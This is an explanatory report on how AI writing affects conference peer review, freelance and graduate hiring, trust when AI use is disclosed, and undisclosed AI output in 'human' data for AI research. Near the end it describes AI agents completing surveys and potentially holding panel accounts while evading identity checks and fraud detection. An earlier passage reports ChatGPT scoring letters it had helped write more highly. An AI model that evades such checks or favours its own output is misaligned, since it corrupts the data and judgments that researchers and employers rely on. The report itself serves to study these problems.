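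ICLR and ICML both hold reviewers responsible for everything they submit, whatever tools they use. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 83% of reviewers who had used a language model said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews. Some respondents thought a review was still the reviewer's own if they could defend each claim, while others insisted that the reviewer had to do the analysis.

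Reviewers who can defend each claim a model makes protect authors from invented faults, but if they only check the model's list, they may never look for points it missed. At AAAI, 49% of the committee members who answered thought the AI review had overlooked points that a human would probably have caught.

Reviewers are also difficult to hold to account afterward because, as Li notes, someone whose review tests as AI-written can claim to have used AI only to polish a draft. Li would let editors discard reviews they strongly suspect are fully AI-generated, without having to prove misconduct. This is a sensible use of uncertain evidence, because discarding a review does little harm to the reviewer. But the editor may have to find a replacement and could lose a correct criticism.

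Authors may object to AI reviews even if the reviews are excellent. Submissions are often confidential, and a reviewer who uploads one to a chatbot may give an unpublished idea to a company that keeps the data. ICML's looser policy therefore allowed only tools that limit how long they keep data and do not train on it. But an author whose paper falls under the strict policy cannot check whether reviewers obey it.

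Conferences that provide the AI themselves can ask for consent. STOC 2026 offered authors an optional AI review visible only to them and the programme's organisers. When Kim and colleagues asked about labelled AI reviews at ICML, 32% of respondents supported an opt-in service, 22% wanted such reviews for every paper and 30% wanted none.

### The flood of submissions

Heavy workloads help explain why reviewers turn to AI, and the workloads are growing. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. STOC's programme committee reports that submissions to ICLR rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Submissions to two theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, rose by 50% and 66% in a year.

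AI research was expanding before language models could write papers, so AI writing is unlikely to account for all of this growth. The extra papers are also not all bad. Feige (2026) wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that it was becoming more common for work done almost entirely by AI to be as good as papers at major theoretical computer science conferences.

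STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. For 2027, its committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. It limited each author to five papers, ended anonymous submission and required authors to make their papers public. Even so, STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions. The five-paper limit reduces submissions from the most prolific authors but does nothing about a large number of people who each submit one or two papers.

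The committee argued that authors should be willing to stand behind their work, and that knowing their names makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. However, reviewers may be kinder to famous authors. Once a paper is published, reviewers can also give it to a language model without leaking it, though STOC still requires the authors' consent.

STOC requires authors to submit a video talk with each paper, which should last 20 to 30 minutes. They may use AI to help with slides and editing, but an author must appear and give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos. If they did, 1,665 videos of 25 minutes would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. That gives authors a strong reason to understand what they submit, but it could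 also lead reviewers to reject a correct and important paper because its author is nervous or struggles with spoken English.

STOC's committee calls its rules experiments. ICLR has chosen different limits for 2027, allowing 20 papers per author but only one for anyone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field. These newcomers are more likely to be unfamiliar with the field's standards, but they also have the most to gain from a second chance. Limits like these can be enforced without detecting AI use because they apply however a paper was written. This also means that someone who has generated six bad papers is held back no more than a researcher with six good ones.

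## What has AI writing done to hiring?

Employers use job applications, as universities use essays, to judge what the writer can do. The best data on how AI has changed this come from websites where clients hire freelancers for small jobs, because these sites record the applications, the hires and how the work turned out. On one of these sites, a well-tailored application lost most of its hiring advantage within two years of ChatGPT's release. There is less evidence about ordinary salaried jobs, and it is more mixed.

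### Tailored bids on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, an employer posts a job and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and their 2.7 million applications. The platform logged when workers opened a job post and when they applied, which gave a rough measure of how long each proposal took. Before ChatGPT, the average time was about a minute and a half.

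To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model from Meta compare each proposal with its job post and give it 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine criteria. Five criteria covered tailoring, including whether the worker had clearly read the post and understood the goal of the task, and four covered general quality, including grammar and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal that nearly duplicated another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. The final score ran from 0 to 18.

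They then estimated how much a worker would have to cut their price to improve their chance of getting the job as much as a better proposal would. All the figures in this table come from observed applications and hires.

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut equal to one extra point | about $9 | about $3 |
| Price cut equal to one standard deviation of score | $26 | $15 |
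| Price cut equal to one standard deviation of reputation | $28 | $46 |

Before ChatGPT, employers had a good reason to value tailoring. Among the workers they hired, those whose proposals scored 3 points higher for tailoring were about 5 percentage points more likely to complete the job and receive a five-star rating. After ChatGPT, this relationship disappeared. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted a five-star job almost as well as before, but employers cannot see that time, which they used to be able to infer from the proposal. In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced a tool that writes a proposal in one click. Among proposals written with it, those that took longer tended to score lower.

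The value of tailoring a proposal began to fall soon after ChatGPT's release and fell further after the platform launched its own AI tool, so AI is a likely cause. Proposals' scores varied more than before, because some workers used AI and others did not, but employers gave the differences less attention. Employers also had more to read, since the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 after.

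### A simulated market without proposals

Galdin and Silbert's results for the most and least able workers come from a simulation. Nobody observed the workers' ability, so the researchers inferred it with a model in which able workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal:

cost of effort = (time spent)² ÷ (2 × exp(ability))

In the model, workers keep improving a proposal until the extra effort outweighs the better chance of a job. Doubling the time makes the burden of effort four times as large, and adding 1 to ability divides that burden by about 2.7. If two workers have the same prospects and one spends much longer on the proposal, the model implies that this worker is more able.

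The researchers fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals, leaving employers to choose by price, reputation, country and how soon the worker applied. Simulated employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning price fell 5%, from $108 to $103. Workers as a group lost about 4% of what they gained from the market, while employers gained slightly because lower prices more than made up for the less able workers they hired.

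Able workers lost so much because they also tended to need higher pay to accept a job. Without proposals, they had to compete more on price, and those who needed the most pay lost 24% of their hires. If able workers had tended to accept lower pay, competing on price would have helped them.

A simulation can isolate the effect of losing the written signal, which real data cannot do because AI also changed coding itself. The actual average winning price fell by about 5% too, but so did prices across all applications, perhaps because AI had made the work quicker. In the simulation, proposals are useless, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight, so the 19% and 14% figures probably overstate what had happened by then.

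### Gains for one applicant

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the one-click tool on the same platform, using 5 million cover letters for more than 100,000 jobs. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers compared the change in those workers' results with the change in everyone else's.

Using the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by about 3.6 percentage points, roughly half the pre-launch average of 7%. But the result was significant only at the 10% level, and the effect faded after two months. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the tool appeared, which makes the tool's own effect harder to isolate.

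The effect on employers' use of cover letters was clearer. The correlation between a letter's tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, and the correlation with job offers fell by 79%. Employers relied slightly more on workers' review scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 5%. Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs filled or completed.

The gain for individual workers is compatible with this because employers choose among applicants. A worker with a better letter can get a callback that would otherwise have gone to someone else, even if the number of jobs doesn't increase.

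Most workers submitted the tool's draft with little or no editing. Applications that workers spent longer editing did better, even when compared with others from the same worker. One standard deviation more editing time was associated with an increase of about 0.3 percentage points in the chance of an offer, roughly half the average offer rate for AI-assisted letters. Editing may not explain all of this increase, because workers may have spent more time on the jobs that suited them best.

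### When AI makes applications more informative

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows in a model that AI can make applications more or less informative, depending on whom it helps more. Suppose an expert's unaided cover letter would score 7 out of 10 and a novice's would score 5. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 2.5 to the novice's, the gap shrinks from 2 points to half a point, and an employer will find it harder to tell the two applicants apart. If AI instead adds 2 points to the expert's letter and 0.5 to the novice's, the gap grows to 3.5 points.

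AI helps some people more than others for reasons unrelated to expertise, such as skill at prompting, and this adds noise to the letters. In the model, AI improves employers' judgments only if its help increases enough with expertise to outweigh that noise.

In a 2023 experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, 343 people wrote either job applications or pitches for a new business. Each person wrote for one field they had worked in and one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field. They knew which texts had involved ChatGPT.

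The researchers report that access to ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%. The evidence for a loss of accuracy is weaker than this suggests, because the average squared error rose by only about 1%, which could be chance. The evaluators' confidence changed more clearly. They confidently and correctly judged 22% of the texts written without ChatGPT and 19% of those written with it, but they also made slightly fewer confident mistakes with ChatGPT texts.

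The texts were poor evidence of expertise in any case. When evaluators thought a writer was more than 80% likely to have worked in the field, they were right only 54% of the time. Picking texts at random would have been right about 50% of the time, since half of them came from people with experience. Applications for real jobs may reveal more, because they usually include a work history that employers can check.

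### Able people who write poorly

On one measure, ChatGPT increased evaluators' errors by about 19% for writers from English-speaking countries but reduced them by about 16% for writers from other countries. A second measure showed the same pattern, but the result was not statistically significant.

Cowgill and colleagues suggest that knowledge of a field helps people use ChatGPT in a language they do not write well. A teacher from Poland who wants to start an education company may struggle with English prose but know the English names of the relevant software and methods. She can judge whether ChatGPT's draft is good and correct it if it isn't, while someone with equally weak English and no experience of education cannot. Without ChatGPT, both might have sent pitches so clumsy that readers could not tell which of them knew the field.

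An older experiment supports the idea that help with writing can reveal ability. In 2021 Wiles and colleagues gave some job seekers on a freelance platform a program that corrected their grammar and spelling but did not write for them. Most of the job seekers were not native English speakers. According to Cui and colleagues, those with the program got more work, and employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. Bad grammar had apparently kept capable workers from getting jobs that did not require good grammar.

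A program that only corrects errors keeps the applicant's own account of their experience, but a language model can also write that account. On Freelancer.com, the one-click tool improved tailoring about twice as much in the weakest writers' letters as in the strongest writers'. Some of the weakest writers were presumably good programmers. Others were poor programmers whose letters now resembled those of good ones, and employers could not tell the two groups apart.

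### Cover letters for graduate jobs

Applications for salaried jobs often require longer letters. *Labor Market Signals* (2026), by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment on such letters in the Netherlands. The Journal of Labor Economics accepted the paper in February. In spring 2024, 137 students at two universities had an hour to write to one of four large companies about an entry-level job. The researchers gave some students access to ChatGPT and blocked it for the rest. Two recruiters from the company then judged each letter without knowing about the experiment.

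ChatGPT improved the letters' overall grade by 0.22 standard deviations, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. Weaker letters gained most, and the improvement came mainly in the openings and closings. Recruiters' interview decisions depended more on the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the writing, neither of which clearly improved. Students often asked ChatGPT for help with the motivation section, but only they knew why they wanted the job. ChatGPT cut grammatical errors by almost 40% but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

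Students with ChatGPT were not significantly more likely to be offered an interview. Abbas Nejad and colleagues describe the effect as negligible, but the experiment was too small to show that. The 95% confidence interval runs from 27% lower odds of a better interview rating to odds more than twice as high. The students also used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the result is a poor guide to what AI can now do for a motivation section.

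In a second experiment, which the team registered as *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs* (2024), 401 recruiters from the research platform Prolific judged some of the same letters online. They could not tell better than chance which applicants had used ChatGPT. When the researchers told them who had used it, recruiters became more likely to invite the applicants who had written the best letters without it. Applicants who write well on their own are therefore less likely to be invited when employers cannot tell who had help.

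The Dutch study and the Freelancer.com studies both found that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak written applications. They reached different conclusions about whether this helps the applicant, probably because employers in the two settings look for different things. A freelance client with dozens of bids for a small coding job wants to know who has read the post, and a model given only the post can write a bid that suggests the applicant read it. A graduate recruiter wants personal reasons for applying, which the model has to get from the applicant.

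### Skill and price on Upwork

AI could also make employers care less about skill. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied 49,610 workers on Upwork, another freelance platform, from 2021 to March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts workers would get from their profiles and hourly rates, then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions. They compared the results for job categories that AI can largely do with those for categories it can barely do.

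After ChatGPT's release, the combined weight of workers' skills, credentials and reputation fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed categories relative to unexposed ones. The weight of price rose by about 1.1%, and clients shifted towards cheaper workers. Siddiq and Zhang's explanation is that if AI makes everyone's output more similar, clients have less reason to pay extra for a better worker.

This differs from the explanation for Freelancer.com, where employers still want able workers but cannot identify them from a proposal. Either process could push employers towards cheaper workers, but on Freelancer.com price had about the same effect on hiring in 2024 as before ChatGPT, and reputation mattered more. The time workers spent on their applications still predicted good results, which suggests that who did the job still mattered.

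The Upwork data cover two more years of AI progress, so skill may really have come to matter less by 2026. But Siddiq and Zhang had no cover letters, only the profiles and prices that workers displayed in March 2026. If workers rewrote their profiles after 2021, those profiles would partly differ from what earlier clients saw. The study also leaves out workers who closed their accounts, who may have been the ones AI affected most.

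### Interviews, tests and trials

Employers who trust applications less will want other evidence. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators said they would pay about $37 for a background check or market research, and $2.10 to $2.40 more when a writer had used ChatGPT. These were survey answers, and the evaluators did not spend their own money. In a follow-up survey, recruiters most often preferred an interview as the alternative.

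Galdin makes similar suggestions in the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. For valuable jobs, employers could talk to applicants or test them live. For other jobs, they could hire someone to do the first 10% of the work before offering the rest.

Interviews take too long for small jobs. Talking to all 63 applicants for 20 minutes each would take 21 hours, for a job that pays about $108. The employer could interview only a few, and without useful proposals would probably choose them by reputation. A short trial is more practical. Paying three people to each do the first tenth of the job would cost about $32, although some tasks cannot be divided that way.

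In Vaccari's model, a supervised trial has to be long enough to deter less able workers from meeting its standard. Suppose that looking able is worth $10 to an applicant, and that each hour of the trial costs an able worker $1 in effort and a less able worker $4. A three-hour trial would cost the less able worker $12, so only able workers would complete it to the required standard. If the employer can supervise only two hours, the trial would cost the less able worker $8 and still be worth attempting. Able applicants would then have to distinguish themselves in some other way as well, such as with a more impressive application, which AI has made easier to imitate.

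Remote interviews and tests bring back some of the uncertainty about who did the work. A candidate can read a model's answers from a second screen, and a stand-in can take the interview under the candidate's name. The studies of cover letters and proposals do not measure how often either happens. An identity check would catch the stand-in but not the second screen. A supervised in-person interview guards against both, but traveling to one is harder for people who live far away, have a disability or care for children. Employers could make this easier by holding only the last round in person and paying for travel.

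Some employers may instead ask a language model to sort the applications. This would save time but could reward the wrong people. Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters, and it consistently gave higher scores to the ones it had helped write, even though they hadn't told it which those were. An applicant could improve their chances by using the same model as the employer.

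### Who loses when referrals replace applications?

The economist Kessler, whom Fortune (2026) interviewed about cover letters, describes hiring as a "hidden market", one that allocates something valuable without relying on price alone. Other signals, such as personal connections and recommendations, also affect who is hired. A referral is harder to fake than a letter because the person who gives it risks their own reputation, but only applicants who know the right people can get one.

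Newcomers have the most to lose if employers rely more on referrals or past work. On Freelancer.com, about 71% of the workers who applied before ChatGPT had never won a job there. Galdin and Silbert estimated that employers would pay about $87 more for a worker with a high reputation than for an otherwise similar newcomer. A newcomer could offset $26 of that gap by writing a proposal one standard deviation better. By 2024, the same improvement was worth $15, and a good reputation had become more valuable.

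A newcomer can still cut their price to win a first job and build a reputation, though this is easier for someone with savings than for someone who needs the full fee to pay the rent. Hiring by referral is harder on newcomers, because a person without contacts in an industry cannot get a referral by working cheaply for strangers. Recent immigrants and people whose parents did other kinds of work are more likely to lack those contacts.

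Employers may also rely on group stereotypes. Cowgill and colleagues point to American laws that stopped employers from asking about criminal records early in hiring. Research found that some employers then relied more on race and other protected characteristics. A similar response to AI-written letters would harm able applicants from groups that employers distrust. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, removing proposals shifted hiring rates between levels of ability much more than between countries or levels of reputation. But the simulation kept employers' preferences between groups fixed, so it could not show an increase in prejudice.

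Referrals do the least harm when they are only one way to get an interview and everyone takes the same test afterwards. An employer could reserve some interviews for applicants with no referral or work history, chosen at random from those who meet the basic requirements. Some would be weak candidates, but the employer would also meet able people it would otherwise miss.

### A proposal for academic hiring

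Universities that hire researchers have a related problem, because a long list of publications is no longer as hard to produce without ability. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal from a group of theoretical computer science faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

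The limit on papers removes most of the advantage of using AI to produce many of them. It also lets a committee test candidates properly, since it can question someone closely about three papers but not about thirty. A candidate who used AI heavily could still do well if they understood the results and could build on them, which is much of what a department wants from a colleague.

However, as with a student's essay, explaining a theorem does not show that the candidate could have found it. A committee could learn more about this by discussing with candidates how they would approach an unfamiliar problem. The cut-off date also favours older candidates, who can show any number of papers from before July 2026. Someone who began publishing after that date can show only three, so the committee would have to rely more on the test or on letters from their supervisors.

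## What do disclosure and suspicion do to trust?

Universities, journals and employers would have much less need to detect AI if people truthfully disclosed how they used it, and many institutions now ask them to. But people who admit using AI tend to lose some of their readers' trust, while those who say nothing usually escape notice. This encourages people to stay silent and gives readers a reason to doubt everyone's work, even when the writer used no AI.

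### Why hiding AI use can pay

Suppose readers give a writer 10 points of trust for work they believe is unaided, 8 if the writer discloses AI help, and 4 if the writer is caught hiding it. Suppose they also assume that writers who don't disclose AI use didn't use any. If the chance of being caught is 5%, a writer who hides AI use gets an average of 9.7 points (0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 4), compared with 8 for disclosing it. Hiding AI use earns more trust on average as long as the chance of being caught is below one in three.

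Readers will not stay so trusting for long. Suppose they learn that 60 of every 100 writers use AI and that all 60 hide it. Three are exposed, so 57 of the remaining 97 writers used AI. A reader who cannot tell these 97 apart would give each about 8.8 points. The 40 honest writers therefore lose 1.2 points each for something they did not do. Stating that they used no AI would not help, because the AI users could say the same. Hiding still earns AI users an average of 8.6 points, so they have no reason to stop.

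If 95 of the 100 writers used AI, however, silence would look so suspicious that hiding AI use would earn only 7.9 points on average, slightly less than disclosing it. Some AI users would then do better to disclose, but not all of them, because each disclosure makes the remaining silent writers look a little more honest.

### The penalty for admitting AI use

*Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers, legal analysts and investors. In each, participants had less trust in people or firms that disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements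 disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

Disclosing AI use reduced trust even when people said that AI had only proofread their work or that a human had reviewed its output. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use, which is why the example above sets a larger penalty for getting caught than for disclosing.

In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and to read a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some also saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their trust in him averaged 2.38, versus 2.81 among the others, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. With so few participants, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87 standard deviations, but a second experiment found the same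 pattern. People may expect more personal effort in a dismissal letter than in a routine report.

Participants who knew the director had used ChatGPT thought that his methods were less typical and that he was less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann suggest that an unusual practice prompts people to look for other faults, so the loss of trust may fade as AI becomes routine. One of their earlier results is some evidence against this, because even people who often used AI trusted others less for admitting they used it. But someone can use AI every day and still think it is out of place in a particular job.

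Other researchers have found a similar penalty in some settings but not all. In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found that readers thought less of messages that AI had written or helped to write. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites similar results for news but mixed ones for advertising, and notes that all this evidence comes from American, Dutch and British participants. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with different kinds of AI disclosure. Their trust fell when the disclosure was detailed but not when it was one line long, although a study of this size could easily miss a small effect.

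According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduced trust whether or not participants already suspected it.

In assessed work, a lower opinion of someone who discloses AI use can be reasonable. If a student says that a model supplied the argument of an essay, the teacher should conclude that the essay is weaker evidence of the student's ability. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which readers trusted a text equally with or without an AI label, but thought its creator less qualified and less hard-working when it had one. The student who discloses is still treated unfairly, because one who used AI in the same way and said nothing keeps the teacher's good opinion.

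Writers who don't disclose AI help may also benefit from its polish. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 802 readers played a game that measured how much they trusted the writers of short paragraphs. The study describes an "AI trust advantage" for writers who had AI help. But it left out pairs of paragraphs in which the writer preferred their own version, so it mostly compared writers' unaided paragraphs with AI versions they liked at least as much.

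### Readers who suspect but cannot tell

In an early experiment, Jakesch and colleagues (2019) showed people the profiles of Airbnb hosts. When readers believed that AI had written some of the profiles and people the rest, they trusted hosts less if they suspected their profiles were AI-written. *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, which studies suspicion in Amazon book reviews, calls this the "Replicant Effect" and explains that it depends on the mix of AI and human writing. Amazon has the same mix, and readers know that some books are AI-generated but usually cannot check any particular one.

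In practice, honest writers whose work looks like AI to their readers lose more to suspicion than others do, rather than each writer losing 1.2 points as in the example above. Many readers are also bad at telling whether AI wrote a text. In the test by Russell and colleagues, people who rarely used language models flagged about half of the human-written articles as AI. The disputes over literary prizes suggest that some readers will keep doubting a writer even after an official review finds no wrongdoing.

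Some honest writers, such as the journalist Alex Kirshner, change their style to avoid suspicion. One case does not show how common this is, but honest writers have a reason to do it. In the example, one who could remove all suspicion would gain 1.2 points, which would justify some time on rewriting. People who hide their AI use can rewrite too. If both groups do, readers are no better at telling them apart, and both have put time into avoiding words and sentence patterns that may have suited the purpose best.

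### How often do researchers disclose AI use?

The best evidence on how people respond to disclosure rules comes from scientific journals. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in the journal PNAS in February 2026) examined the rules of 5,114 leading journals and estimated AI use in 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI writing, and nearly all of these policies allowed it if authors disclosed it. AI use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one.

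He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimated that by then, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that the study does not establish that journals' policies caused the rise in disclosure. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to the share of all journals that have one. Some policies may have been too new to affect these papers.

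The true disclosure rate is probably higher, because He and Bu looked for statements only in the methods and acknowledgments. Many journals ask for a statement just before the references, and a few collect it in a cover letter or submission form. But even if He and Bu missed nine out of ten disclosures, the rate in early 2025 would have been only about 4%. Researchers are much more open in surveys. Digital Scholarship's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) reports that 62% of the more than 2,400 researchers surveyed said they used AI for research and publication tasks.

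He and Bu suggest that authors do not disclose AI use because they fear for their reputations, an explanation that Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) put in its headline. The experiments on trust make this fear reasonable, but He and Bu did not ask authors why they had said nothing. Some may have believed that they had nothing to disclose. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that, in imagined cases of AI-assisted writing, people who took the reader's perspective were more likely to consider disclosure necessary than those who took the writer's.

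Vague rules allow this disagreement. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found that 35 of 65 computer science conferences had a disclosure policy, most of them borrowed from four large professional societies. None of the societies' policies specified which details to disclose. A critic whom Bradford quotes in The Scientist wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing", because nobody can say where light editing stops being light.

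A compulsory form does not by itself ensure disclosure. *Why students don't disclose AI usage (and how faculty can address it)*, a blog post from the writing-software vendor Trinka, describes a 2024 study at King's Business School in London. Up to 74% of students left a mandatory AI declaration on their coursework coversheet incomplete. Some may have used no AI and thought the section did not apply to them, so the figure does not measure how many were hiding AI use.

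### Why do mathematicians disclose more?

Disclosure of AI use has become far more common in mathematics. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of new preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, the mathematician De Bie (2026) read all 152 papers posted in two fields during one working week in mid-September. Of these, 61 (40%) disclosed using AI, 53 of them for the mathematics and 8 only for tasks such as language editing or figures. Six stated that their authors had used no AI, and the other 85 had no statement about AI use. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*.

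Much of the gap between this and 0.1% is due to timing. He and Bu's count ended in early 2025, and even mathematicians rarely disclosed AI use until the summer of 2026. Other fields have changed too. In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, Abrishami found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model. But Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) describes an analysis of papers published in December 2025. If AI use was as common in the preprints as in those papers, only about one user in five disclosed it.

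The counts also measure different things. He and Bu checked two sections of each paper for AI help with writing, whereas the figures for mathematics in Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* come from AI models that read the full text of papers mentioning AI. Only 5% of the papers De Bie examined disclosed AI use solely for language, figures and the like. Mathematicians may be no more willing than biologists to admit that a chatbot polished their English, but they may be more willing to say that it helped with a proof.

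Mathematicians have good reasons to disclose AI help. One who presents a model's idea as their own takes credit for a discovery that they did not make and that may be someone else's. Admitting AI help probably also does them less harm, since readers can check a proof regardless of who found it. And silence protects an author less once readers assume that almost everyone uses AI, as in the example with 95 AI users. These explanations all fit the figures, but the counts don't distinguish between them.

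Social pressure may also contribute. De Bie wrote to all the authors whose papers he read and asked those without a statement to add one. Several promised to, but some authors refused to name the model they had used.

### Has trust in institutions fallen?

The disclosure experiments measure trust in a particular person or firm, so they do not show whether people trust degrees, journals or job applications less than they did before ChatGPT. To find out, researchers would need answers to the same survey question from before and after ChatGPT's release. If people said in a single poll that AI makes them doubt degrees, that would show they are worried, but their trust might already have been falling for other reasons.

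People's behavior can be more informative than what they say. On Freelancer.com, for example, employers who lost faith in written proposals gave more weight to workers' reputations on the platform. An employer might also ignore cover letters but trust degrees as much as before, so surveys should ask about each kind of evidence separately.

### Making honesty pay

Schilke and Reimann describe three options for organisations: leaving disclosure voluntary, making it compulsory, or building a culture in which people regard AI use as legitimate. In the first example, with a 5% chance of exposure, a change in culture would make disclosure the better choice only if it cut the penalty for disclosing from 2 points to less than 0.3.

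A compulsory disclosure rule makes hiding AI use riskier. Schilke and Reimann think such a rule could succeed if organisations enforce it strictly, for instance with AI detectors, but warn that without enforcement the people who comply are the ones who lose trust. Detectors can also wrongly flag honest writers, who may lose the most trust of all because readers will think they both used AI and lied about it.

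Kretschmer argues in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that mathematics journals and conferences should require detailed disclosure. In his own essay, he discloses using an OpenAI model for several tasks, such as checking facts and finding words when he could remember only their definitions. De Bie wants authors to state which models they used and for which theorems or sections, or to state that they used no AI. He reports that the publisher Springer will require an AI statement with every new submission by the end of 2026.

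If every author has to make a statement about AI use, anyone who wants to hide it must lie outright. Some will be reluctant to do that, and those who lie will face more damage if they are exposed. The statement also shows reviewers which parts of a paper to check. However, if scientists react like the news readers in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, the most useful statements will also reduce trust in their authors the most. Journals could lessen this effect by showing reviewers the statement only after they have given a first opinion of the paper.

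A teacher cannot set a disclosure aside in the same way, because it is evidence of what the student did. The teacher can say in advance which uses carry no penalty, such as checking spelling in a history essay, so that students have little reason to hide them. But if a student used AI to do the task that the essay was meant to test, an honest declaration ought to lower the mark, so students who have done this will always have a reason to keep quiet.

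## How much of the "human" data used in AI research comes from humans?

AI developers pay people to write examples, compare answers and take tests, and treat the results as evidence of what people know or prefer. Contamination is the presence of undisclosed AI output in data that is supposed to come from people. Researchers have measured it mainly in online surveys and small paid writing tasks. Their estimates range from 1% of respondents or less to more than 80%, depending on the platform and what they counted. None of these studies covers the companies that sell human work to AI developers.

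### Where people enter AI development

A developer usually starts with a model that has learned to predict text, then uses human work to shape its behaviour and test the result.

| Human contribution | What people do | What they hand in |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Write good answers for a model to imitate | Text |
| Preference data | Choose the better of two AI answers | A choice, sometimes with written reasons |
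| Grading guides | List what a good answer must contain | Text |
| Safety labels | Mark whether a request or an answer is harmful | A label |
| Test questions | Write problems with known answers | Text |
| Human baselines | Attempt a task, so that developers can compare an AI's performance with people's | Text or choices |

Researchers now openly use models for some of this work. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to plan research projects. One language model extracted research goals and grading guides from published papers, and another graded the plans. People took part only at the end, when 25 machine-learning experts compared the plans and checked the guides. This is not contamination, because readers know which judgments came from AI.

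Developers get human contributions from their own staff, contractors, annotation companies that recruit and manage workers, and crowd platforms, where people sign up to do small tasks online. Two of the best-known are Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific, which specialises in research participants. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of these, 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers, including 58 who did so to evaluate the output of models and 38 who did so to train models.

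Crowd workers usually earn a fixed amount per task, which rewards speed. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey, or $15 an hour. Someone who used a chatbot to finish it in two minutes would earn $37.50 an hour. Hourly pay would remove that gain, though a tired worker might still use a chatbot to avoid effort. Workers also depend on their ratings. Xu and Malkin accepted only people whose earlier clients had approved more than 98% of their work, so a worker who is unsure of their English has a reason to submit polished text. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, have registered an experiment on such incentives that runs until the end of 2026 and involves about 3,000 Prolific participants.

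### Help, delegation and infiltration

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that the debate about AI in surveys mixes up three situations. In the first, a person answers the survey with help from a language model, usually with the written questions. In the second, a person gives an AI agent a survey link and lets it complete the whole survey. In the third, agents hold accounts in a panel (a platform's pool of registered participants) and complete one survey after another without human involvement.

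An AI agent given a survey link only has to get through one questionnaire. To stay in a survey panel as a member, it also has to pass identity checks, build up a believable history and avoid detection by software that looks for suspicious patterns across accounts and devices. Evidence that agents can get through a questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that they are active in panels.

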